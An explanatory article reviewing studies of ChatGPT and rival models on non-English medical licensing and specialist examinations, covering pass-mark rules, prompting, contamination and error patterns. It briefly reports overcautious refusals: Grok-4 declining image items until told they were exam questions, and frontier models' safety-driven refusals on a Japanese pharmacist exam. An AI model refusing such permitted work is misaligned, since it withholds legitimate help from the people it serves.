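# ChatGPT on medical licensing and specialist board examinations in languages other than English, and what a pass means

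## How an examination turns answers into a pass, and how ChatGPT is made to sit one

ChatGPT is a chat service that the American company OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. It runs on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times since the launch. In early 2023 researchers began giving these models the written examinations that doctors take. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide*, reviewed 45 studies of licensing examinations from 17 countries and regions. Of these studies, 34 covered an examination from a country where English is not the main language. They excluded another 137 papers because these covered specialty examinations.

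The main result is nearly always that a model passed or failed. Understanding that result requires knowing how the examination works for people and how the researchers gave it to the model.

### What the examinations decide

A licensing examination is a national test that a graduate must pass to practise a profession. Japan's medical examination has 400 questions. Graduates take it after six years of study, and about 90% pass. Korea's written test in January 2022 had 320 questions, and 96.6% of its 3,305 candidates passed. Examinations with pass rates this high exclude the weakest few candidates but do little to identify the good ones among the rest.

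Specialist board examinations come years later, at the end of specialty training. Poland's, the Państwowy Egzamin Specjalizacyjny (PES), has a written test of 120 questions and an oral part. A doctor must pass both parts and complete the required courses and training periods to be recognised as a specialist and practise the specialty independently, according to *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, 2024), which tested GPT models on the written part only.

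Spain's MIR (Médico Interno Residente) is a specialty-access examination, a competitive test that ranks graduates for training posts. Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, report that 13,711 people sat the paper of January 2025 for 9,007 posts. The ranking combines the examination score (90%) with the candidate's academic record (10%). "Pass" is a loose word for this. A candidate can clear the minimum and still miss the specialty they wanted, or get no post at all, so the more telling figure for a model is the rank its score would have earned. (It has no academic record to add, of course.)

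### Items and pass marks

Test makers call a question with its answer options an item. The most common format is the single-best-answer item. *Prompt engineering for single-best-answer multiple-choice questions in licensing examinations* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a short patient case, a focused question and five options, one of them correct. The wrong options, called distractors, should look plausible. Poland uses five options and Spain four, so blind guessing gets on average 20% of items right in Poland and 25% in Spain.

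Some Japanese items are harder to guess because they ask for two or three of five options and state how many. A blind guess at two out of five succeeds one time in ten. Combination items list several numbered statements and offer sets of them as the options, for example "1 and 3", so someone who is sure about one statement can often rule out half the options. Images such as X-rays, skin photographs and heart tracings accompany about a quarter of Japan's items and the first 25 of the 200 in the Spanish exam.

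The simplest way to set a pass mark is a fixed percentage. Poland requires 60%, or 72 of 120 items. China's 600-item physician examination also requires 60%, and Korea requires 60% overall and at least 40% in every subject. The choice of 60% is mostly habit. Kim, Kang and Park (2022), in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, point out that regulations fix the Korean figure and that critics find no measurement basis for it. *Three controversies over item disclosure in medical licensure examinations* adds that a hard examination can fail people who would have passed an easier one, because the pass mark stays the same when the difficulty changes.

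The alternative is to set a cut score for each exam. In the Angoff method, a panel of experts imagines a barely competent candidate and judges how likely that person is to answer each item correctly. Kim, Kang and Park tried a yes/no version on the actual 2022 Korean exam. Fourteen specialists judged all 320 items, and each specialist's cut score was the number of items they marked "yes". They then reviewed the panel's average and the share of candidates who would pass at that score, debated, and voted again. After five rounds and 800 minutes, the cut score had fallen from 217 to 198.

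The same panel also used the Hofstee method, in which members judge the paper as a whole. Each member names the lowest and highest pass mark and failure rate they would accept. Those four numbers define a line on a graph, and the pass mark is the score at which that line meets the curve of the candidates' scores.

| Rule applied to the Korean paper of 2022 | Items needed, of 320 | Candidates who pass |
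|---|---|---|
| Fixed 60% (the rule in force) | 192 | 96.6% |
| Yes/no Angoff, fifth round | 198 | 95.1% |
| Hofstee, second round | 204 | 93.3% |

All three rows use the same answers. About 110 of the 3,305 candidates pass under the top rule but fail under the bottom one, and a model with 195 correct answers would pass only under the top rule.

A *Standard setting* study makes the usual distinction between absolute standards, which a candidate meets or misses regardless of how others do, and relative standards, which depend on the group's performance. Spain uses a relative standard by ranking its candidates, who earn three points for each right answer and lose one for each wrong answer. Japan combines the two approaches, with a fixed pass mark of 80% on the items it classes as essential and a pass mark set each year for the rest.

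### From the question booklet to a score

In August 2025, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues gave the 2019 and 2025 Japanese medical licensing examinations to GPT-5 and three rival models. Their paper, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), shows the procedure well because its methods section includes nearly every choice the researchers made.

One team began with the questions and official key, both of which Japan's health ministry publishes. They had to drop seven of the 800 items, four because the ministry had declared them invalid and three because their images were not public. Other teams lose far more at this stage. Pokrywka and colleagues wrote a program to download the Polish exam papers, but had to leave out every paper from 2021 and 2022 because the files contained no machine-readable text.

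The 2019 and 2025 exam papers were chosen to give at least a rough check for contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. GPT-5's training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data, is September 2024. The ministry released the 2025 paper in April 2025, so GPT-5 cannot have trained on the official version, but it may well have trained on the 2019 paper.

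It is less certain that the Polish exams were absent from the models' training data. The Polish medical chamber put its exam papers online on 3 April 2023, after the September 2021 cutoff of GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4 version that Pokrywka and colleagues tested, but before the December 2023 cutoff of their newer GPT-4 version. They thought it unlikely that the newer version's training data included the answers, since the keys were in separate files inside zip archives, but they could not rule it out, and they used the older version to compare specialties. Even when an exam is released after the cutoff, the training data may include some of its content, because candidates discuss questions online before any official release and examiners return to the same topics.

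Liu and colleagues switched on GPT-5's thinking mode, which makes it a reasoning model, meaning it works through intermediate steps before answering. They switched off web search and the memory feature, which carries information from one chat to another.

Studies also differ in the prompt, which is the instructions and question text that the model receives. Liu and colleagues entered each item without instructions. Pokrywka and colleagues put a short Polish instruction before every item, telling the model to choose one option and reply with a single letter. In *Performance of ChatGPT on Chinese national medical licensing examinations*, the prompts also distinguished items with one correct answer from items with several, which matters if an exam mixes them.

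How questions are put to ChatGPT can change its score considerably, at least for older models. In their 2024 review, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a pooled accuracy (the share of items answered correctly) of 85% in studies that used a prompt and 79% in studies that did not. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 68% and 54%. The studies covered different examinations, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Jang and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, made a more direct comparison using Korea's licensing examination for traditional medicine. Better prompts, including translation into English and notes on Chinese terms, raised GPT-4's score on the same questions from 51.8% to 66.2%, enough to cross a 60% pass mark.

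Prompt-tuning can also become a kind of cheating, usually unintentionally. Two teams in the review repeated the questions ChatGPT had got wrong, adding a phrase such as "Are you sure?", and it corrected up to 84% and 88.9% of them. But choosing which questions to repeat requires the answer key. Benito and colleagues avoided this problem by asking "Are you sure?" after every answer, and the gain was only two questions out of 176 for GPT-4o and one for o1. *Performance of Generative Pretrained Transformer on the National Medical Licensing Examination* also avoided it, by tuning its prompts on Japan's 2022 exam and taking the final score from the 2023 exam.

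Researchers either paste each item into the chat window by hand or write a script that sends the items through OpenAI's programming interface (API). The script is faster and lets them choose an exact model version and set the temperature, which controls how random the wording of an answer is. The chat window is closer to what a student or doctor uses, but OpenAI can change the model behind it during a study. On 6 November 2023, for example, it moved the training cutoffs of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forward. More than half of the 45 studies in the 2024 review give no exact test dates, so nobody can tell whether they were run before or after such a change.

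Scoring is mostly simple. Two of the Japanese researchers marked every answer against the key and never disagreed. The difficulty comes from answers that don't fit the expected format. Some models chose two options where the item allowed one. Grok-4, one of ChatGPT's rivals, refused to answer six items whose images showed faces or genitals until the researchers explained that the question came from a licensing examination. When software does the marking, it sometimes cannot find a letter in the reply, and researchers have to decide whether to count the answer as wrong.

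The last step is to compare the model's results with a standard. Liu and colleagues applied Japan's official scoring rules to each model's answers, which is stricter than comparing an overall percentage with a rough threshold. Many teams also compare the model with people, and it matters which people. Benito and colleagues had the answers of 5,066 candidates who had uploaded them to a preparation company's website, and the joint answers of that company's instructors, who could consult textbooks.

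### Choices that move the score

Images are the most visible of these choices. Benito and colleagues dropped the 25 image items because o1 could not accept pictures. This was fair to o1, but it meant that o1 did not sit the same paper as Spanish candidates. Scores usually drop when researchers keep the images. GPT-5 answered 97.3% of Japan's text-only items correctly and 93.6% of those with images. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and several of Anthropic's Claude models on four Spanish specialty-access papers. The odds of a correct answer on an image item were about a third of those on other items when the models were given the picture, and about a ninth when they were not. The two conditions came from different examinations (medicine had its images, nursing and pharmacy did not), so the difference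 only suggests that seeing the picture helped.

Researchers can give ChatGPT one item per chat or the whole exam paper at once. The choice matters because a language model takes the entire conversation so far as its input, so earlier items and its own earlier answers can affect later ones. Uploading the full paper as a file saves hours of copying but creates this problem. Careful studies open a new chat for each item. Liu and colleagues made an exception for 40 series of linked questions about the same case, where a human candidate would also see the earlier parts. More than half of the studies in the 2024 review also don't state which method they used.

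Web search can defeat the purpose of testing a model on an exam newer than its training cutoff, because the model can look up an answer key that the ministry published last month. The Polish and Spanish researchers kept search off, the Polish ones by using the programming interface, which gave the models no web access. Their results therefore measure what the models produce unaided, and probably underestimate what a user with search on would get.

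Repetition gets the least attention, and most studies run each item only once. A model can answer the same item differently on two occasions, and Pokrywka and colleagues note that slight variation remains even at temperature 0. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also ran each item once, and they state that their confidence intervals exclude variation between runs.

Reasoning effort is a newer setting that may affect scores. On single-best-answer questions in internal medicine, *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* reports higher odds of a correct answer in Thinking mode than in the faster Instant mode, though the practical difference was small.

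### The models in order

A result belongs to one model at one date. These are the main OpenAI models in the examination studies, and their successors.

| Model | Release | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | Behind ChatGPT at its launch |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Later dated versions include gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-0125-preview |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Accepts text, images and audio |
| o1 | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full) | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
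| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning model |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Has a thinking mode |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Instant, Thinking and Pro modes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Current models |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported the launch on 18 November. Examination studies lag well behind model releases. García-Hidalgo and colleagues published their results for GPT-5.2 in late October 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Old results are also becoming impossible to repeat, since OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API that month.

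### What "pass rate" means, and why it jumps

"Pass rate" can mean at least two things. For people, it is the share of candidates who pass, such as the 96.6% in Korea. For a model, it is the share of examinations passed, such as the 75% for the newer GPT-4 version, which passed 222 of the 297 Polish papers. Neither is the model's accuracy. The Japanese GPT-4 study with the tuned prompts uses "minimal passing rate" to mean the pass mark. In the 2024 review's count of GPT-4 passing in 26 of 29 cases, a "case" is a study, and nine of the 26 had reported "satisfactory performance" rather than a pass.

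The difference between accuracy and the share of examinations passed is worth working through with numbers. Take a paper of 120 items with a pass mark of 60%, so that 72 correct answers are enough. Suppose that a model would answer a proportion *p* of all such items correctly (call this its true accuracy) and that the paper is a random draw from them. The number of correct answers then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of a pass is

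P(pass) = Σ C(120, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(120 − *k*), summed over *k* from 72 to 120.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing one paper | Papers passed out of 297, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 16% | about 47 |
| 60% | about 54% | about 160 |
| 65% | about 89% | about 265 |
| 70% | about 99% | about 295 |

If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its score on a single paper typically varies by about five items either way, depending on which questions are drawn. It passes slightly more than half the time because a score of exactly 72 counts as a pass. At 65% accuracy the chance of passing is 89%, and at 70% a pass is close to certain. A modest gain in accuracy near the pass mark can therefore greatly increase the number of examinations passed, while a gain from 80% to 95%, well above the mark, hardly changes it.

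The same luck limits what one exam paper can show about accuracy. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, Wojtas, Pak and Górski (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the autumn 2024 anaesthesiology paper. It got 99 of 120 items right, or 82.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.7% to 88.3%. ChatGPT passed safely, but the width of the interval makes 82.5% a rather imprecise estimate of its accuracy.

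Results on real papers vary more than the table suggests, because a model's accuracy differs between specialties. The older GPT-4 version scored 82.5% on a family medicine paper and 39.2% on an orthodontics paper, both too far from the pass mark for luck to plausibly have changed the result. Results change more easily when the score is near the pass mark. On the autumn 2020 angiology paper, the older version answered 71 items correctly and failed, while the newer version answered 72 and passed.

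## Japan's medical licensing examination, 2018 to 2025

To pass Japan's medical licensing examination, a candidate must meet all three of its separate conditions. Researchers have tested ChatGPT models on every exam from 2018 to 2025. The models clearly failed in early 2023, then passed very narrowly in some later studies, and reached about 96% accuracy in August 2025.

### Three ways to fail

Candidates answer 400 items over two days in February. Blocks B and E form the required section, which has 100 items on what the examiners expect every new doctor to know. Fifty are knowledge items, which ask for a fact and earn one point each, and fifty are clinical items, which describe a patient and earn three points each. The pass mark for this section is 160 of 200 points (80%), regardless of how other candidates score. The other 300 items, in blocks A, C, D and F, form the general section and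 earn one point each.

This layout dates from 2018. Before then, the examination had 500 items over three days, according to Seo's *National Licensure Examination for Medical Practitioners* (2022). Since the change, the health ministry has set a single cut score for the general section from the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' scores, so the cut score moves from year to year. It was 209 of 300 in the ministry's 2021 results notice, *第115回医師国家試験の合格発表*, and 230 and 221 in the notices for 2024 and 2025. A model with 225 points would have passed that section in 2021 and 2025 and failed it in 2024. *第119回医師国家試験・総評* (2025), by the preparation company M3E, judged the 2025 paper harder than the 2024 one, above all in the general section, which is consistent with the lower cut score.

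On most items, candidates choose one option out of five. The 2019 exam had 338 of these, 52 items that required two options, seven that required three, two calculations and one item with six or more options, according to INFORMA for medical's *113回国試特集* (2019), a review of that year's exam for students. Candidates earn nothing on an item that requires two options unless both choices are right.

Under the third condition, which is unusual, a candidate who chooses more than a few prohibited options (*kinshi-shi* in Japanese) fails regardless of score. These are wrong answers that could do grave harm if a doctor acted on them. When the health ministry (厚生省, 1998) set out the idea, it had in mind matters that lead directly to a patient's death or to irreversible loss of organ function.

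Estimates of how many prohibited options an exam contains vary. *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations* (Kasai, Kasai and colleagues, 2023) gives the number as more than 20 in one place, more than 25 in another, and between 26 and 40 a year in its results table. Liu and colleagues (2026) put it at about 10 items. Some of the gap may come from one paper counting options and the other counting items. The bigger problem is that the ministry does not disclose which options are prohibited, so researchers rely on educated guesses by exam-preparation publishers. Any count of ChatGPT's prohibited choices is therefore an estimate.

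### GPT-4 passes six papers, sometimes by a point

At the end of March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, Kasai and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the 2018 to 2023 examinations. They published the questions, answer key and all the models' answers as a benchmark (a shared set of test questions) called IgakuQA, from *igaku*, "medicine". Unlike many benchmarks in other languages, which are translated from English, IgakuQA contains only questions written by Japanese examiners, so it also covers topics a translated set would miss, such as Japanese law.

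Each prompt gave three example questions from the 2006 exam, then the new question in Japanese. A program checked the reply against the answer key. The team kept the questions with images, about a quarter of the exam, but sent only their text because OpenAI's API did not accept images at the time. This is stricter than dropping those questions, as most early studies did.

The table shows the points scored and the ministry's pass marks. The "student majority" is the score of an imaginary candidate who always gives the answer that most real candidates gave.

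| Year | Required: pass mark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Student majority | General: pass mark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Student majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 160 of 200 | 123 | 161 | 196 | 208 of 299 | 143 | 221 | 276 |
| 2019 | 160 of 200 | 100 | 170 | 196 | 209 of 296 | 150 | 215 | 274 |
| 2020 | 158 of 197 | 118 | 168 | 195 | 217 of 299 | 148 | 219 | 276 |
| 2021 | 160 of 200 | 143 | 173 | 200 | 209 of 300 | 154 | 225 | 277 |
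| 2022 | 158 of 197 | 124 | 164 | 195 | 214 of 297 | 163 | 228 | 287 |
| 2023 | 160 of 200 | 120 | 170 | – | 220 of 295 | 140 | 221 | – |

(Kasai and colleagues give the required mark for 2022 as 157. The ministry's notice for 2022 has 158, which makes no difference to the result.)

GPT-4 passed all six papers. GPT-3.5 passed none and missed both marks every year, and GPT-3 scored lower still.

In 2018, GPT-4 scored 161 points on the required questions, where the pass mark was 160. It could have missed one more knowledge item, worth one point, and still passed. Missing one more clinical item, worth three points, would have made it fail the whole examination, even though it cleared the general section by 13 points. In 2023 it scored 221 on the general section against a pass mark of 220, so two more mistakes there would have made it fail. A model that answers about 75% of such items correctly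 will typically score about seven items higher or lower on a different set of 295 questions, so margins of one or two points depend a good deal on luck.

Kasai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 still fell well short of the student majority, but the majority scores higher than a typical student because pooling thousands of answers cancels out individual mistakes. If 45% of candidates choose the right option and the rest scatter over the four wrong ones, the majority answer is correct even though most candidates got the item wrong. The average candidate scores much closer to the pass mark. For 2025, Liu and colleagues cite a preparation school's estimate of about 230 points in the general section, where the pass mark was 221.

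Kasai and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to explain its steps before answering, which did not help. Having it translate each item into English first raised its general score in five of six years, but not nearly enough to pass. Its required score changed erratically and fell by 33 points in 2021. GPT-4 tended to miss the items that students missed. Its 2023 result was in line with earlier years. The team believed that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before the 2023 examination, so this is mild evidence that exam questions in the training data had not inflated its earlier scores.

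### Prohibited choices, and the cost of Japanese text

One question describes a 75-year-old man with lung cancer that has spread to his bones. He lives alone, wants to spend his last days at home and is in worsening pain. He begs the visiting doctor, "Please let me die today." The options include asking him why he feels that way and offering to help him die peacefully at once. GPT-3.5 selected the offer to help him die, and its output stated that Japan's Medical Practitioners' Act recognises euthanasia. Euthanasia is illegal in Japan, and the option is a prohibited choice.

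In another question, a 40-year-old woman is 30 weeks into her first pregnancy and has sugar in her urine. The correct answer is to advise her to divide her food into four to six meals a day. GPT-3.5 chose oral blood-sugar-lowering drugs if the diet failed. This was also a prohibited option, because such drugs may be dangerous in pregnancy, including to the fetus.

The pregnancy answer concerns a drug's effect, which is the same everywhere, but the euthanasia answer depends on where the patient lives, because some countries allow doctors to help patients die. This difference matters for languages other than English. Kasai and colleagues found other local errors, such as GPT-3.5 assigning a duty of Japan's quarantine stations to its public health centres.

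Estimates of prohibited choices were available for the five exams from 2018 to 2022. A candidate who chooses more than three prohibited options in one exam fails. GPT-4 chose two across all five exams, and never more than one in a year. GPT-3.5 chose five in 2019 alone, and GPT-3 exceeded the limit in four of the five years. The students' most common answer was never a prohibited option.

Using GPT-4 in Japanese also cost more than using it in English. A language model splits text into pieces called tokens, and OpenAI charges by the token. GPT-4 usually needed more than one token for a single Japanese character, whereas a common English word often fits into one. In an example from Kasai and colleagues, a prompt took 447 tokens in English and 779 in Japanese, about 1.7 times as many, and they put the usual ratio at roughly two. The extra tokens also reduce how much text fits into the context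 window, the maximum a model can take in at once. A Japanese user could therefore give GPT-4 only about half as much of a patient's record as an English-speaking user could, though this does not make any single answer wrong.

### Several verdicts on the 2023 paper

Several teams chose the February 2023 exam because it was newer than GPT-4's training data. In *Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Japanese Medical Licensing Examination*, Takagi, Watari and colleagues (2023) entered the questions in Japanese on the ChatGPT website between 16 and 18 March 2023. They dropped five questions that the ministry had excluded from scoring and another 141 that contained images, tables or underlining, which left 254. GPT-3.5 answered 50.8% of them correctly and GPT-4 answered 79.9%. The candidates' average was 84.9%.

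Takagi and colleagues reported GPT-4's results on the general section in two categories, which together come to 135 of 176 items correct, or 76.7%, above that year's pass mark of 74.6%. GPT-4 scored 73.3% in one category, but the ministry applies the mark to the section as a whole. In the required section it answered 87.2% of the items correctly, above the 80% pass mark, although the team did not give clinical items the triple weight they carry in the exam.

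GPT-4 outscored human candidates on the hardest items but trailed them on the easiest. On the 60 items that fewer than 80% of candidates had answered correctly, GPT-4 scored 73.3% and candidates scored 56.3%. On the easiest items, GPT-4 scored 87.8% and candidates scored 98.7%. *Performance Comparison of ChatGPT-4 and Japanese Medical Residents* (Watari, Takagi and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern on a different test, which Japanese doctors sit during their first two years of training. GPT-4 scored 70.1% on 137 text-only items and second-year residents scored 55.8%, but GPT-4 trailed by 17 points on the items that residents found easy.

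The model did worse than people on easy items and better on hard ones partly because of how the teams sorted the items. They called an item easy because nearly everyone had got it right, so people cannot do badly on easy items, and a model that makes its mistakes in different places must look worse there and better on the hard ones. Sorting does not fully explain the result on the residents' test, where GPT-4 got fewer of the easy items right (65.7%) than of the middling ones (82.1%). Watari and colleagues point to questions on medical interviewing and professionalism, where it scored 63.2% and the residents 71.8%, but with only 19 such items the difference could be chance.

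*Performance of Generative Pretrained Transformer on the National Medical Licensing Examination* (Tanaka, Nakata and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a series of prompts on the text-only items of the 2022 exam. With a plain Japanese prompt, GPT-3.5 earned 52.8% of the points on the required questions and 53.2% on the general questions. Translating the items into English first raised the scores to 61.5% and 54.6%. Adding sample answers, and telling the model to translate each item into plain English and summarise it before answering, raised them to 65.8% and 62.9%. GPT-4 scored 88.8% and 81.5% with those same prompts, a larger gain than all the prompt changes combined had produced.

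These figures include a *Correction* that Tanaka and colleagues published in August 2026, which changed the 2022 results. Most of the changes are small. The largest change in a score is GPT-4's on the required questions, which falls from 90.9% to 88.8%. The correction also lowers GPT-3.5's rate of unusable answers with the tuned prompts from 7.6% to 4.1%. It gives GPT-4's rate of unusable answers inconsistently, as 0.3% in one sentence and 1.1% in another. It does not change the result of the 2023 test, which is the more important one.

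On the 262 text-only items of 2023, GPT-4 with the tuned prompts earned 82.7% of the required points (129 of 156) and 77.2% of the general points (139 of 180), against pass marks of 80.0% and 74.6%. It passed, but two more wrong clinical items in the required section would have made it fail. When the team included the image items, again sending only their text, GPT-4 narrowly failed both sections, scoring 78.5% and 73.2%.

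GPT-4 passed the complete exam in other studies, including one by Kasai and colleagues. Another was *Evaluating Chat GPT-4o's Comparative Performance over GPT-4 in Japanese Medical Licensing Examination* (2026), by a group of cardiologists in and around Osaka. They used the ChatGPT website between August and December 2024 and pasted in screenshots of the images.

| GPT-4 on the complete 2023 paper | How it received the items | Required (pass mark 160) | General (pass mark 220) |
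|---|---|---|---|
| Kasai and colleagues | Japanese text, three example items | 170 | 221 |
| Tanaka and colleagues | Text translated into English, tuned prompts | 157 | 216 |
| The Osaka cardiologists | Japanese text and images, one-line instruction | 161 | 231 |

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had updated GPT-4 by late 2024 and the Osaka group left out two items whose images the ministry had withheld. Still, the tuned prompts did worst. On the 2022 paper, which Tanaka and colleagues had used to develop them, they scored 173 required points against 164 for Kasai's simpler prompts. On the 2023 paper, they scored 13 points lower than Kasai's. Their wording may have been fitted to the quirks of the 2022 items, but 13 points is only four or five clinical items, so the difference could also be due to chance.

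Whether the Osaka result counts as a pass depends on the limit for prohibited options. By a publisher's estimates, GPT-4 chose two of them in 2023. The ministry allowed up to three in most years, but Tanaka and colleagues give the 2023 limit as two, so GPT-4 would have passed exactly at the limit. Takagi and colleagues say that choosing two is enough to fail, in which case GPT-4 failed. In three of the four prohibited choices that the Osaka group examined across all its papers, GPT-4 recognised the part of the body and the type of scan but missed the crucial abnormality.

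Tanaka and colleagues also had physicians go through the 56 items that GPT-4 got wrong in their 2023 test. They put 33 down to gaps in medical knowledge, spread over many specialties. In one, GPT-4 recommended breathing into a paper bag for hyperventilation, an old remedy that can harm patients whose lungs are the cause. Another 17 concerned Japan's own health system, 14 of them in public health, where the answer depends on national laws and guidelines. Four were arithmetical, including a slip over decimal places that came from the translation into English. (The last two were a translation problem and a missing answer.)

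### GPT-4o and GPT-5

After these narrow passes, GPT-4o passed comfortably. In the Osaka study, it scored 190 of 200 points in the required section of each of the 2022, 2023 and 2024 papers, and between 256 and 272 points in the general section. It chose no prohibited options. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, after the ministry had published the answers to the 2022 and 2023 papers. The 2024 paper came later, and GPT-4o did about as well on it as on the older papers, getting 267 of 300 general items right against a cut score of 230.

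GPT-5 scored higher still in the August 2025 test by Liu and colleagues, answering 764 of 793 questions (96.3%) correctly across the 2019 and 2025 exams. Under the official scoring rules, it lost fewer than 10 of the 200 required points and earned about 290 of the 300 general points in 2025. It chose no prohibited options.

Comparing scores on the 2019 and 2025 exams is a check on memorisation, because the 2025 exam is newer than GPT-5's training data. GPT-5 got 379 of 393 questions right on the 2019 exam (96.4%) and 385 of 400 on the 2025 exam (96.25%), a difference that is not statistically significant. If it had relied heavily on remembered answers, it should have done better on the 2019 exam. The 2019 exam was somewhat harder for students, which could have hidden a small benefit from memory. But GPT-5 got 64 of the 71 hardest questions right in 2019 and 59 of the 62 hardest in 2025, so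 if anything it did better on the hard questions it had never seen.

GPT-5 did about equally well on knowledge and clinical items, according to the yearly results in Liu and colleagues' paper. It got 146 of 149 knowledge items right in 2025 and 144 of 151 in 2019, for a total of 290 of 300, or 96.7%. On clinical items it got 474 of 493, or 96.1%. The paper instead reports 99.0% and 95.4% because it divides the same counts by 293 and 497. It concludes that the latest models have nearly mastered textbook facts and that their errors cluster in clinical questions, but the corrected totals do not support this. They nearly eliminate the gap for GPT-5 and reverse it for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did slightly better on clinical items. GPT-5's overall score of 96.3% is not affected.

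GPT-5 still scored lower on questions with images than on text-only questions, and the difference was statistically significant. The gap was much smaller than GPT-4's, though, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant gap.

A physician and a medical student reviewed the wrong answers and sorted most of them into three patterns. GPT-5's most common error, accounting for 12 of its 29, was choosing several options, always including the right one, when the item wanted only one. Under the instructions in the 2026 question booklet (厚生労働省), two or more answers to a one-answer item count as wrong, but this error is easy to fix. Liu and colleagues entered the items without instructions, while Takagi and colleagues had told the model to choose a single option unless the item asked for more. With a similar instruction, GPT-5 might have scored closer to 98%.

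Misread images accounted for another 10 errors. The reviewers noticed that the models reversed left and right on X-rays and CT scans. By convention, these images show the patient as if facing the viewer, so the patient's right side appears on the left, and a doctor who forgets this could operate on the wrong side.

Only three of GPT-5's errors followed the remaining pattern, choosing the wrong priority. These items ask for the best immediate next step in a complicated case, where several options may be reasonable at some point. They come closest to the decisions a doctor makes on a ward. Liu and colleagues caution that examination items, which have one agreed answer and little ambiguity, probably make the models look better than they would be in practice.

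The February 2026 exam would be the next clean test for GPT-5, but there seems to be no published result for any ChatGPT model on it yet. Of the 9,980 people who took it, 91.6% passed, according to *2026年 医師国家試験の合格率は91.6％！* (2026), a summary by the education publisher Obunsha (旺文社 教育情報センター).

### Other Japanese licences

*KokushiMD-10* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,588 questions from the Japanese national licensing examinations of ten health professions, including medicine, dentistry, nursing, pharmacy and midwifery. The questions come from 50 examinations held between 2020 and 2024, each with its own pass rules. GPT-4o did well in medicine, averaging 433 points out of 500 from text alone and 437 with the images, but it passed only about 70% of the 50 examinations. Dentistry was one of its weaker subjects.

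The lowest scores on this benchmark are harder to believe. GPT-3.5 averaged 11 points out of 500 in medicine, though random guessing would earn nearly 100 and the same model had scored 266 on the 2020 paper in tests by Kasai and colleagues. The scoring program probably could not read most of GPT-3.5's answers, because the prompts demanded a strict output format. GPT-4o's results do not show this problem, but the claim that many models passed no exams partly reflects how well they followed formatting instructions.

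Reasoning models scored higher than GPT-4o on Japan's veterinary licensing examination. In *Performance evaluation of generative pre-trained transformer on the National Veterinary Licensing Examination*, Kako, Kato and colleagues (2026) gave the 2023 examination to GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 in April and May 2025, with three attempts at each item. GPT-4o averaged 77.5%, o1 92.2% and o3 93.0%. GPT-4o would have failed, because it scored 55% in a section that relies heavily on pictures and has a pass mark of 60%. Both reasoning models scored about 81% in that section.

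The team then tested whether more elaborate prompts or English translation improved o3's results, and found no significant difference among six combinations. In 2023, by contrast, translating into English had helped GPT-3.5. With plain Japanese prompts, o3 averaged 92.9% on the 2024 and 2025 exams. It scored slightly higher on the 2025 exam (93.4%), which is newer than its training data, than on the 2024 exam (92.3%).

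When asked each of the 657 items in the 2024 and 2025 exam papers three times, o3 gave the same answer every time on 597 and at least two different answers on the other 60, or 9%. A study that asks each item once, as nearly all the medical ones do, misses this variation. The model erred most often in basic professional knowledge, which includes veterinary law, with an error rate of 12.5% compared with 3.3% in fundamental science. GPT-4 had shown the same weakness with Japanese rules on the medical exam two years earlier.

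By mid-2026, AI models were scoring so high on the pharmacists' examination that it was becoming hard to use it to tell them apart. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) covers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three competing models on all 345 items of the 107th examination, including those with images. The researchers found accuracy close to the maximum. However, safety rules led to refusals to answer some questions, a new source of lost marks because the researchers counted each refusal as wrong.

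## Licensing examinations in China and Taiwan

About half a million people take China's physician examination each year. GPT-3.5 failed every paper from 2017 to 2021 in the physician, pharmacist and nurse examinations. GPT-4 then passed the physician examination comfortably. Chinese companies' models have since outscored OpenAI's on the same papers, so these examinations are a useful test of how much the language of the questions matters.

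### What the three examinations cover

The physician examination has a practical part and a written part, and researchers have given ChatGPT only the written part. That part has 600 one-point items and a pass mark of 360. The items cover basic science, clinical medicine, preventive medicine and medical humanities, and some concern health policy. About half of all items describe a patient.

The pharmacist examination has four papers of 120 items each, two on pharmaceutical knowledge, one on drug regulation and one on practical skills. Some items have several correct answers. The nurse examination has two papers of 120 items each, one on professional practice and one on practical skills.

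Studies usually apply a 60% pass mark to all three examinations. For nurses this is an approximation, because the official mark is 300 points on a converted scale and the examination centre does not publish the conversion (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *From knowledge to judgment*).

These examinations have much lower pass rates than Japan's. About 55% of physician candidates passed in 2022, and the published pass rates for pharmacists ranged from 14% to 29% between 2017 and 2022.

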